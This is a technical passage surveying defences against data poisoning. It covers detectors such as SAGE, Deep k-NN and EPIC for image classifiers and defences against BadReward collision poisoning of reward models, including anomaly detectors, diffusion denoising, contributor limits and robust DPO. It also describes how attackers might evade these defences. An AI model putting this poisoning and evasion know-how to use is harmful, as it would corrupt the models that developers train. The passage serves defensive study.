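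In Yang and colleagues' tests with a frozen encoder, EPIC reduced the success rate of feature collision from 40% to 0% and of Bullseye Polytope from 86% to 1%, without lowering accuracy. On a network trained from scratch, it reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1% but also lowered accuracy from 94.95% to 90.26%.

A milder setting of EPIC kept more of that accuracy. Gradient matching attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against it, and the model's accuracy was 92.5%. In the same test, the attacks succeeded 10% of the time against spectral signatures, with 93.0% accuracy, and 11% of the time against activation clustering, with 90.9% accuracy.

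### How SAGE compares images with known poisons

Deep k-NN needs no example of a poison, but it can only find poisons whose features lie among those of images with another label. SAGE instead checks whether an image resembles known poisons. In the default test, the defender has 22 verified images from the training set: two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two poisons from the class the attacker used as a base.

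A classifier trained on 22 images would overfit, so Han and colleagues use a vote that has nothing to fit. The defender's own encoder φ turns every image into 256 features. Let sim(x, v) be the cosine similarity between the features of x and those of a verified image v, which is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Let g be 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image. The estimated probability that x is a poison is

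P(x) = Σ_j exp(τ · sim(x, v_j)) g_j / Σ_j exp(τ · sim(x, v_j)),

where j runs over the verified images. The developer removes x if P(x) is at least 0.5. The constant τ determines how strongly the most similar images dominate the vote.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the two verified poisons, 0.7 to the two clean images of its class and 0.3 to the other 18. If τ is 13, each poison has a weight of about 120,600, each clean image of the same class about 8,960, and each of the rest about 49. The poisons hold 93% of the total weight, so SAGE removes the image. Without weighting, the poisons would have 2 of the 22 votes, or 9%.

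The outcome depends heavily on τ. With τ = 3.5, the same image gets a probability of 38% and stays. The paper reports a learned value of about 13 in one table and 3.5 in another, for what appear to be the same settings, so anyone repeating the experiments would have to find out which is right.

Han and colleagues train the encoder on CIFAR-100, a related dataset of 100 classes, before they see the poisoned data. Each training step uses 200 images as references and predicts the classes of 600 others by the same similarity-weighted vote. This teaches the encoder to place images of the same class close together. Training takes about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images takes four minutes.

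It is unclear why this works, because the attacker built the collisions for a different encoder. The poisons must resemble each other in some other way. All poisons in a trial have the same target and come from the same class, so the attack may leave similar traces in each. The experiments showed these traces for three attacks, but not that every attack leaves them.

### What the three defences found

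Han and colleagues tested SAGE, Deep k-NN and EPIC against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. They used 500 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and 250 among Tiny ImageNet's 100,000. Each cell of the table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded, followed in brackets by the average number of poisons among the images removed. In all trials, an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels.

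| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Deep k-NN | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, CIFAR-10 | 15% | 0% (490 of 995) | 0% (34 of 221) | 0% (388 of 9,192) |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% (500 of 847) | 20% (65 of 252) | 10% (448 of 9,243) |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 75% | at most 5% (482 of 844) | 10% (19 of 205) | 10% (58 of 19,405) |
| Bullseye Polytope, Tiny ImageNet | 30% | 10% (126 of 187) | 20% (78 of 220) | 30% (87 of 40,036) |

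With larger pixel changes, SAGE also found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average, and no attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded in more than one of the 20 trials (5%) in any setting. SAGE removed only 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set, although up to half of the removed images were clean.

SAGE did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of the 250 poisons. The attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%, but that is a change from six successful trials to two, which could be chance. Han and colleagues suggest that the attack fails when too few of its poisons remain.

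Deep k-NN found only 34 of 500 collision poisons here, after finding 799 of 800 in its original test. The original poisons contained a faint copy of the target and had no fixed limit on how much each pixel could change. With a limit of 8 levels, many poisons probably stayed close to their own class, so their neighbours had the same label. Raising the limit to 22 levels increased the number Deep k-NN found from 34 to 115 for feature collision and from 65 to 219 for Bullseye Polytope. A collision poison that stays among its own class also does little harm, which would explain why the attack never succeeded against Deep k-NN at 8 levels, even though Deep k-NN missed most of the poisons.

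The number of poisons found is a poor guide to whether an attack will fail. Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of poisons that would still make an attack succeed. This set contained only 8% of the poisons (about 40 of 500) for gradient matching on a network trained from scratch, but around 90% for attacks on frozen encoders. Removing a modest share of the poisons could therefore be enough to stop an attack on a frozen encoder.

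Against gradient matching, EPIC discarded 39% of the training set, almost 20,000 images, but found only 58 of the 500 poisons. Discarding the same number of images at random would have removed about 194. Yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. Yang and colleagues' argument explains this, because ineffective poisons have similar gradients and form large clusters, which EPIC keeps.

The two teams got different results when they tested Deep k-NN against gradient matching. In Han and colleagues' test, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 10%. In Yang and colleagues' test, which used 100 poisoned datasets and shorter training, the rate fell only from 25% to 21%. The second test has more trials, but its attack was already weak without the defence.

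When Han and colleagues trained networks from scratch, accuracy was 94.9% without a defence and 89.8% with SAGE, which removed less than 2% of the images. Accuracy was just as low with Deep k-NN, which removed only 0.4%. Removing so few images is unlikely to lower accuracy by five points, so the defended networks may have differed in another way, such as their training settings.

Balance across classes mattered more than size for the clean part of the verified set. When Han and colleagues drew the clean images at random instead of taking two from each class, they needed about five verified poisons instead of two to find most of the others. They also removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. If the verified set contains no clean horse, an ordinary horse has no similar clean image to match and may be closer to a poison than to any clean image in the set.

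SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, which still worked on 13% to 46% of images with the trigger. Han and colleagues also warn that an encoder trained on everyday photographs may not separate poisons from clean images in other fields, such as medical imaging.

### Attackers who expect a defence

Most of these tests use attackers who do not know that anyone will filter the training data. Aghakhani and colleagues say so, and add that an attacker who expected Deep k-NN could place extra poisons close to the first ones, so that their labels support each other in the neighbour vote.

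Yang and colleagues' threat model allows the attacker to know the defence, but the poisons they tested came from existing attacks that were not designed to evade it. An informed attacker would need effective poisons whose gradients stay similar throughout training, so that none is isolated. They expect the search for such poisons to take a lot of computation, and leave for future work whether choosing base images carefully would help.

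Han and colleagues discuss informed attackers but don't test one. An attacker who doesn't know which clean images the defender will verify would find it hard to imitate them. But SAGE relies on poisons resembling one another, and an attacker could make them more varied without knowing the encoder or the verified set. Each poison might then be less effective, but nobody has measured by how much.

*META-SIFT* is an exception. Its method selects a small clean subset from a poisoned dataset, and the 1,000 images it selected contained no poison even when Zeng and colleagues altered the poisons specifically to evade it. They tested this with a label-flipping attack and two backdoors, but not with feature collisions.

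*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes existing defences as generally specific to known attacks and without guarantees. Good results against current attacks are therefore weak evidence that a defence will work against new ones.

### Where verified poisons would come from

SAGE needs only two verified poisons, but someone has to find them. Han and colleagues suggest forensic work, incident investigation, or inspection by experts or crowds. But in a study they cite by Zeng and colleagues, inspectors missed over 86% of the altered images that had correct labels.

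Each inspector saw one set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisons from a single attack, and judged whether each image was clean and matched its label. Three inspectors checked each set.

The inspectors caught 91.67% of the images with false labels. On poisoned images with correct labels, they did little better than flagging a tenth of all images at random, which would catch about 10% of the poisons. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. If that rate applies to attacks that keep the correct label, inspecting a typical set would yield about 14 real poisons and 82 false alarms.

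The five attacks of this kind came from three papers on clean-label backdoors, not from *Poison Frogs*. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people would do better with larger ones. Inspection still seems a poor way to find poisons whose pixels have changed by only 8 levels.

If poisons make up 1% of the data, a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 images to find two. An inspector who misses 86% of them would have to check about 1,400 and would also flag around 130 clean images, with no way to tell which two of the flagged images were the poisons.

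Deep k-NN could narrow the search. In Han and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, between 9% and 54% of the images it removed were poisons, compared with 1% of the whole training set. An expert would then have a few hundred images to examine closely, perhaps by comparing each with an earlier copy. Deep k-NN would miss poisons that stayed within their own class in feature space.

An investigation after an attack is perhaps the most realistic source of confirmed poisons, although it can begin only after the attack has succeeded and someone has noticed. If a model accepts a stranger's face as an employee's, the developer knows the target and can look for training images of that employee whose features are unusually close to the stranger's. SAGE could then use the first few confirmed poisons to find the rest before the developer trains the model again.

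The verified clean images also need careful checking. In the CIFAR-10 tests, poisons made up 10% of the base class, so two images drawn from it without checking would include at least one poison 19% of the time. That poison would count as a vote to keep other poisons. Han and colleagues did not test such a mistake. Zeng and colleagues tested a different detector, which relies on 100 clean images. Replacing one of those images with a poison cut the share of poisons it caught from 99.95% to 3.11%.

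## Finding collisions in preference data

A BadReward pair contains two ordinary-looking images and an honest choice between them, so it gives a defender few signs of poisoning. Duan and colleagues tested six statistical detectors on such pairs. The best detector found 23.8% of the poisoned pairs at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Removing the poisoned pairs it found would hardly weaken the attack. Cleaning every image before training stopped nearly all collisions in tests on classifiers, and may be a better approach for preference data too.

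### Six detectors

Each detector gives every pair an anomaly score and flags pairs that score above a threshold. Duan and colleagues set the threshold on clean pairs so that each detector flagged a fixed share of them, called the false-positive rate.

Two of the methods look for unusual features. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average, relative to how much the data vary in that direction. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another of 0.5, a deviation of 2 units counts as a distance of 1 in the first feature and 4 in the second. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and gives a high score to points that end up alone after only a few splits. The researchers applied both methods to the chosen image's features and to the difference between the chosen and rejected images' features.

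The last two detectors use a reward model trained on clean pairs. One flags pairs whose chosen image gets an unusually low reward. The other flags pairs in which the chosen image's reward minus the rejected image's is unusually small or negative. A collided image has the features of a concept the prompt did not ask for, so a clean reward model should give it a low reward.

| Detector | Applied to | Area under the curve | Poisons found at 1% false positives | Poisons found at 5% false positives |
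|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Chosen image | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Isolation Forest | Chosen image | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Difference within the pair | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation Forest | Difference within the pair | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Low reward | Chosen image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Small reward gap | Both images | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

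The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean pair. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5 and, at a false-positive rate of 5%, finds 5% of the poisoned pairs.

The area of 0.808 measures the whole ranking, but a defender can remove only the top of it without losing too much clean data. If the scores of clean and poisoned pairs followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with this area would find about 34% of the poisons at a 5% false-positive rate and 14% at 1%. The measured rates are lower, probably because the clean data contain many unusual images that score even higher than the poisons.

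The area under the curve of 0.808 may also have little to do with the collision. Duan and colleagues warn that the poisons in this test came from Flux.1 and the clean images from 18 generators, so the detector may partly have recognised the generator. The area under the curve fell to 0.529 for differences within pairs, which fits this explanation, because subtracting the features of two images made with the same generator removes much of what they share. Scoring the unaltered base images would help test this. If they score as high as the collided ones, the detector is finding Flux.1 images, and an attacker could avoid it by using the same generators as the rest of the dataset.

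Isolation Forest did worse than guessing because it tended to rate the poisons as more ordinary than the clean pairs. This is plausible, since a collision moves an image towards the features of another normal image, and Sabour and colleagues had found that such images are not outliers. Reversing the score would raise the area under the curve for differences within pairs to only 0.611, and a defender would have no reason to reverse it without knowing which pairs were poisoned.

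The reward detectors used a reward model known to be clean, which a real defender may not have, and still found at most 8.6% of the poisons. For most of the six goals, the clean reward models had little preference for or against the concept, so the collision would not lower the score much. Blood should be easier to detect, because the clean ImageReward model scored the bloody image higher in only 7.8% of comparisons, but the main paper does not report detection results by goal.

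Shan and colleagues had similar trouble finding Nightshade's poisons. They looked for training examples with unusual gradients and found less than 32% of the poisons at a false-positive rate of 10%.

### Removing the flagged pairs from a dataset

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 preference pairs, 200 of them poisoned. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best detector removes about 48 poisoned pairs and 490 clean ones. About 152 of the remaining 9,462 pairs are poisoned, so the defender has given up 5% of the clean data to reduce the poisoned share from 2% to 1.6%.

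At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector removes about 13 poisoned pairs and 98 clean ones, after which 1.9% of the remaining pairs are poisoned. In both cases, only about one flagged pair in ten is poisoned, so checking the flagged pairs by hand would take a lot of work even if people could recognise the poisons.

A poison share of 1.6% may be as harmful as one of 2%. Duan and colleagues trained CLIP-RM with poison shares from 0.5% to 2.5%, using "fruit" as the trigger and strawberries as the concept. The reward offset, which is the average advantage of images with the concept, peaked at about 0.6 with 1.5% poison and then fell slightly. The share of comparisons that images with the concept won kept rising and approached 100% at 2% poison.

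That test used the label-controlled version of the attack. Each pair with a collided image may affect the model less, so removing a quarter of them could matter more. But to cut the poisoned share to 0.5%, the lowest tested, a detector would have to find about three quarters of the poisons.

### Neighbour votes and second opinions

Peri and colleagues used Deep k-NN to find collisions in labelled images. It removes an image whose class label differs from that of most of its neighbours in feature space. This method can't be applied directly to preference data, because an image in a preference pair has no class label, only a win or loss against one other image. An image that won could have lost to a better one.

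A defender could instead compare each pair with others that have similar prompts and similar differences between their two images, and check whether annotators made the same choice. In the earlier two-feature example, the collided image scored 0.8 higher than the inferior one on quality and 0.9 higher on the concept. Most honest pairs with a similar difference would agree with the poison's label, because people usually prefer the better image. Only pairs in which annotators rejected an image because of the concept would contradict it.

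Such pairs are probably rare. If the dataset contains 200 poisoned prompts about a CEO and 50 clean ones, the poisons would have the majority even if all 50 clean pairs contradicted them. This is inferred from how the vote works, not from an experiment. SAGE might be easier to adapt because it compares images with confirmed poisons, but somebody would first have to confirm a few poisons.

Having people judge the pairs again also leaves most of the poison in the data. In the annotator study, the combined verdict matched the attacker's intended label for 91.67% of the poisoned pairs. A second round that removed every pair with a changed verdict would therefore remove only about 17 of the 200 poisons.

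A second round of labeling that removes pairs with overturned labels could raise the poison share, because people often disagree about ordinary pairs. Poisoned pairs may well be easier to agree on, since the attacker makes the inferior image clearly worse. If the second round overturned 20% of the clean labels, 7,840 clean pairs and 183 poisoned pairs would remain, and the poison share would rise from 2% to 2.3%.

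Common quality controls have the same weakness. Duan and colleagues describe platforms that give annotators test questions with known answers and rate each person's reliability. These controls catch careless annotators, so they wouldn't stop BadReward, which depends on careful ones. Some developers also keep only pairs with a clear winner, but the poisoned pairs would pass that filter too.

### Comparing two encoders

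None of the six detectors uses the fact that a collision made for one encoder usually fails in another. A defender could run each image through a second encoder and look for disagreement between the two.

CLIP-type encoders also turn text into features, so the defender can compare two encoders by measuring how well an image matches "a bald man" and "a man with hair" in each. Subtracting one encoder's features from the other's doesn't work, because the two use different coordinates. The defender can also caption the image twice, with captioning models built on the two encoders. For a collided picture of a CEO, the caption from the attacked encoder should describe a bald man, and the other caption should describe a man with hair.

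Duan and colleagues did not test this comparison, and one search of preprints found no published test on preference data. The closest recent method, from *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026), detects altered images by comparing their CLIP features with those of a few fixed captions, without access to the classifier under attack. It relies on CLIP's features being sensitive to small alterations. In BadReward, however, the attacker may have optimised the image against CLIP so that the image's features look like those of a normal picture of the target. The method would probably need a different version of CLIP from the one in the reward model.

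Shan and colleagues tested a defence against Nightshade by replacing all the captions in a poisoned dataset with new ones from the captioning model BLIP. The attack's success rate fell by less than 6%. The new captions often still named the poisoned concept. If an altered picture of a dog has the features of a cat in the generator's encoder, a new caption that says "dog" leaves the harmful pairing in place. This result is mildly encouraging for a defender who compares two encoders, because BLIP often described what a person would see even when the generator's encoder registered the features of something else.

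Captions are sometimes wrong, so a mismatch in one image is weak evidence. But the attacker needs many pairs that share the same trigger and concept, so the defender can also look for mismatches across a group of pairs. Suppose the 200 poisons and 50 clean pairs all have prompts about a CEO, and the preferred image shows a bald man in two of the clean pairs. Captions from the attacked encoder would describe a bald man in about 81% of the preferred images, compared with about 1% for captions from a second encoder. A difference that large should stand out even if a fifth of the captions were wrong. The defender would not need to know the trigger in advance, since a program could compare the two sets of captions for every common word in the prompts. This check is also untested.

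*SAFER* (2025) describes a somewhat similar analysis for text reward models. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's features into parts that are easier to interpret, to find the preference pairs that matter most for a particular behaviour. According to the paper, earlier filters for text preferences used rules of thumb or votes from several models, and were meant to improve data quality.

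An attacker who expects a comparison could search for a collision in both encoders at once. With two encoders of 768 features each, the attacker would still have 98 pixel values to adjust per feature, so the search might well succeed. The defender's best protection is probably to keep the second encoder private or to choose it after the data arrive.

### Cleaning the images before training

A collision depends on a precise combination of small pixel changes, so altering the image slightly may destroy it. A defender can therefore detect poisons by comparing an image's features before and after the alteration, or skip detection and train on the altered images.

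*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) tested the first option on images made to manipulate vision-language models, comparing each image's features with those of flipped or slightly recoloured copies. In MiniGPT-4, the average cosine similarity was 0.860 for normal images and 0.605 for manipulated ones. In InstructBLIP, the averages were 0.496 and 0.310. The features of normal images changed more in InstructBLIP than those of manipulated images did in MiniGPT-4, so a defender would have to set a separate threshold for each encoder. The averages also don't show how many normal images a useful threshold would flag. The paper concludes that the check may work for some models.

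The evidence for cleaning is stronger. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, cleaned all the training images of a classifier with a ready-made diffusion model, the kind of model that also generates images. They first add random noise to each image x:

noisy x = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

where a smaller α means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise. It has learned what natural images look like, so it tends to restore the visible content but not the attacker's particular pattern of pixel changes.

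They tested this cleaning defence on the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, with pretrained encoders known to the attacker. In one set of tests, the attack from *Poison Frogs* succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and never after light cleaning. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 4%, and to zero with somewhat more noise. Light cleaning lowered the classifier's accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points, from about 93.5%. With the strongest noise, accuracy fell to between 77% and 88%. Cleaning also worked for networks trained from scratch, where attacks succeeded 2% to 16% of the time.

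Hong and colleagues can also guarantee that a classifier's prediction won't change if the changes to its training data are small enough. They train many classifiers on differently noised and cleaned copies of the dataset and take a majority vote. For CIFAR-10, they trained 10,000 classifiers in 1.7 days of GPU time. The guarantee would not cover BadReward. The paper highlights a total change of 0.1, measured as distance in pixel space and summed over all the training images. A single collided image with a typical change of four brightness levels per pixel moves by about 6, even if pixel values run only from 0 to 1. The paper's practical results, which required training only one model, matter more here.

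If cleaning worked equally well on preference pairs, it would make the poisons harmless without anyone having to find them. In the two-feature example, the collided image's features would return from (1, 0.9) to about (1, 0), and the annotator's choice would teach the reward model to prefer only quality.

No published test shows this for preference pairs, and there are two reasons for caution. Annotators often choose between images because of small flaws, such as blurred skin or a badly drawn hand, and cleaning might remove or add such flaws after the annotator has chosen. A reward model may need this detail, unlike a classifier that only has to tell ships from frogs. The attacker could also include the cleaning step in the search for a collision. Geiping and colleagues did this with random crops and regained most of their attack's success.

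Resizing or compressing images would take less computation than running a diffusion model, but an attacker could anticipate it more easily. Reward models already resize images to a standard format, and an attacker who knows the encoder will probably know the format too.

### Limiting each contributor's share

A developer could also limit how much data any one person supplies. With a limit of 0.1% per person, an attacker would need 20 accounts to place 200 poisons in a dataset of 10,000 pairs. This would make the attack harder and leave more traces, such as 20 new accounts that all submit pictures of CEOs, though the limit itself would not identify any poisons.

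A limit on each contributor's share of the whole dataset may be too loose, because the poison is concentrated on a few prompts. A contributor allowed to supply up to 1% of the data could submit 100 pairs about CEOs. If there are only 50 others, that contributor has supplied two thirds of the pairs that teach the reward model about CEOs. A limit for each subject would protect better. Either limit works only if the dataset records who supplied the images, and merged public datasets may not. Duan and colleagues did not test contributor limits, and neither did the other defence papers discussed above.

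### A guarantee for linear reward models

Some defences limit the damage that undetected poisons can do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives such a limit for a simple reward model that keeps learning as new feedback arrives. Its attacker is stronger than the one in BadReward. At each step, the attacker knows the current weights and has probability ε of supplying the next example, with any label and any feature vector of length at most 1.

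The guarantee covers collisions because it depends only on the list of numbers that reaches the head, not on what the image or text looks like or whether its label is correct.

The model's reward is w·φ(x). For each example, training uses the vector z = y·φ(x), where y is the human score on a scale from −1 to 1, and minimises

max(0, 1 − w·z) + (s/2)‖w‖².

The second term, regularisation, pulls all the weights towards zero with strength s, which limits the attacker. With step size η, a poisoned example moves the weights by at most η, and every step shrinks them by a fraction ηs. In the long run, the direct contribution of the poisons therefore averages at most εη/(ηs) = ε/s. If 2% of the examples are poisoned, this bound is 6.7 for s = 0.003 but only 0.33 for s = 0.06, the lowest and highest values the researchers tried. This rough calculation leaves out the poisons' indirect effect on how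 the model learns from clean examples.

The actual guarantee accounts for both effects. Let ℓ(w) be the loss that the attacker wants to raise, and let V(w) be any function of the weights. Suppose that, whatever the current weights w and whatever the attacker does next,

ℓ(w) + (expected V after the next step) − V(w) ≤ c.

Adding this up over many steps cancels nearly all the V terms, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The average loss therefore can't exceed c in the long run. Bose and colleagues restrict V to quadratic functions so that a computer can search for one that gives a low c.

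The researchers tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They used a frozen BERT model to turn each prompt and answer into features, then reduced these to the 30 directions with the most variation. The limit c depended heavily on the training settings, and badly chosen settings left the model vulnerable to attack. In related tests on image classifiers with 1% to 5% poison, three simulated attacks never pushed the loss above the limit.

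The regularisation that provides the protection also weakens what the model learns from honest feedback. Bose and colleagues choose the settings by weighing the loss on clean data against the guaranteed limit. The method applies only to a linear head on fixed features, so the guarantee would not cover CLIP-RM, which has three hidden layers. HelpSteer contains scores for single answers, but the same mathematics should work for pairs if z is the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected outputs.

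For an attack with a trigger, the bigger problem is that the guarantee concerns an average, which in the experiments was the average loss on ordinary data. If 0.5% of ordinary prompts mention a CEO and the poison raises the loss on each of them by 1, the average rises by only 0.005. The guarantee could therefore hold even if the reward model consistently preferred bald CEOs. The defender could calculate a separate limit for prompts about CEOs, but only if they thought to check that topic.

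### Training that allows for false labels

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) protects DPO against an attacker who reverses some of the annotators' choices. Its guarantees do not cover attacks that alter the images but leave the labels honest.

Trim-K relies on a result from their earlier attack paper that, in a simplified form of DPO with fixed features, flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. The length of this shift is β times the distance between the two outputs' features, whichever output won. A defender who doesn't know which labels are false can therefore still calculate how much harm a flip could do. Trim-K removes the K pairs where a flip would cause the largest shift. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

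If the attacker has flipped at most K of N labels, the flips that survive can change the average gradient by no more than

K · δ / (N − K),

where δ is the largest shift among the remaining pairs. With 10,000 pairs, K = 200 and δ = 0.5, this is about 0.01. If the 200 removed pairs had an average shift of 1, flipping all of them would have changed the gradient of ordinary DPO by up to 0.02.

But removing 200 pairs, most of which may be honest, also changes the gradient. In the example, the paper's general formula allows for up to 0.03 from this removal, so the total guarantee is 0.04, weaker than the 0.02 for ordinary DPO. Trim-K helps only if the removed pairs are similar enough to the rest that losing them does little harm.

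In one experiment, Yang and colleagues flipped the 30% of labels with the largest possible shifts in a dataset of 160,000 pairs. The trained model's choices diverged from those of a model trained on clean data by 0.155 with ordinary DPO, 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.064 with the softer version. Trim-K helped much less against an attack aimed at a particular outcome. Regularisation alone gave 0.1296, and adding Trim-K lowered this to 0.1176. The researchers call 30% a severe stress test and report that with fewer flips, the defence can do more harm than good. BadReward, by comparison, poisons only 2% of the data.

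The guarantee compares a model trained on flipped labels with one trained on the same pairs with their original labels. A BadReward pair keeps its original label but has corrupted features, so the "clean" model in the comparison would also be poisoned.

Trim-K could still remove some collided pairs by accident. In the two-feature example, the collision increases the distance between the chosen and rejected images from 0.8 to 1.2, which makes removal more likely. But when Duan and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to the differences within pairs, its performance was close to guessing. Trim-K measures distance differently, but this result suggests that the poisoned pairs don't stand out much.

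Duan and colleagues did not test robust training, but they doubt it would stop BadReward. They argue that regularisation makes the planted preference smaller without changing its direction, and that reinforcement learning then amplifies it. This is true if regularisation shrinks all the weights equally, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so halving every reward changes nothing. But regularisation usually shrinks a weight more if few examples support it, so the planted preference, based on 2% of the data, may shrink more than the general preference for quality. Only an experiment could show whether it would shrink enough to stop the attack.

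A defence against collisions would have to prepare the model for altered images as well as false labels. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) does this for classifiers by extending adversarial training to poisoned data. Its plots of the feature space show that the strong collisions in an undefended network largely disappear in the defended one. A similar defence for reward models would require training the encoder too, which developers who use a frozen CLIP avoid because of the cost.
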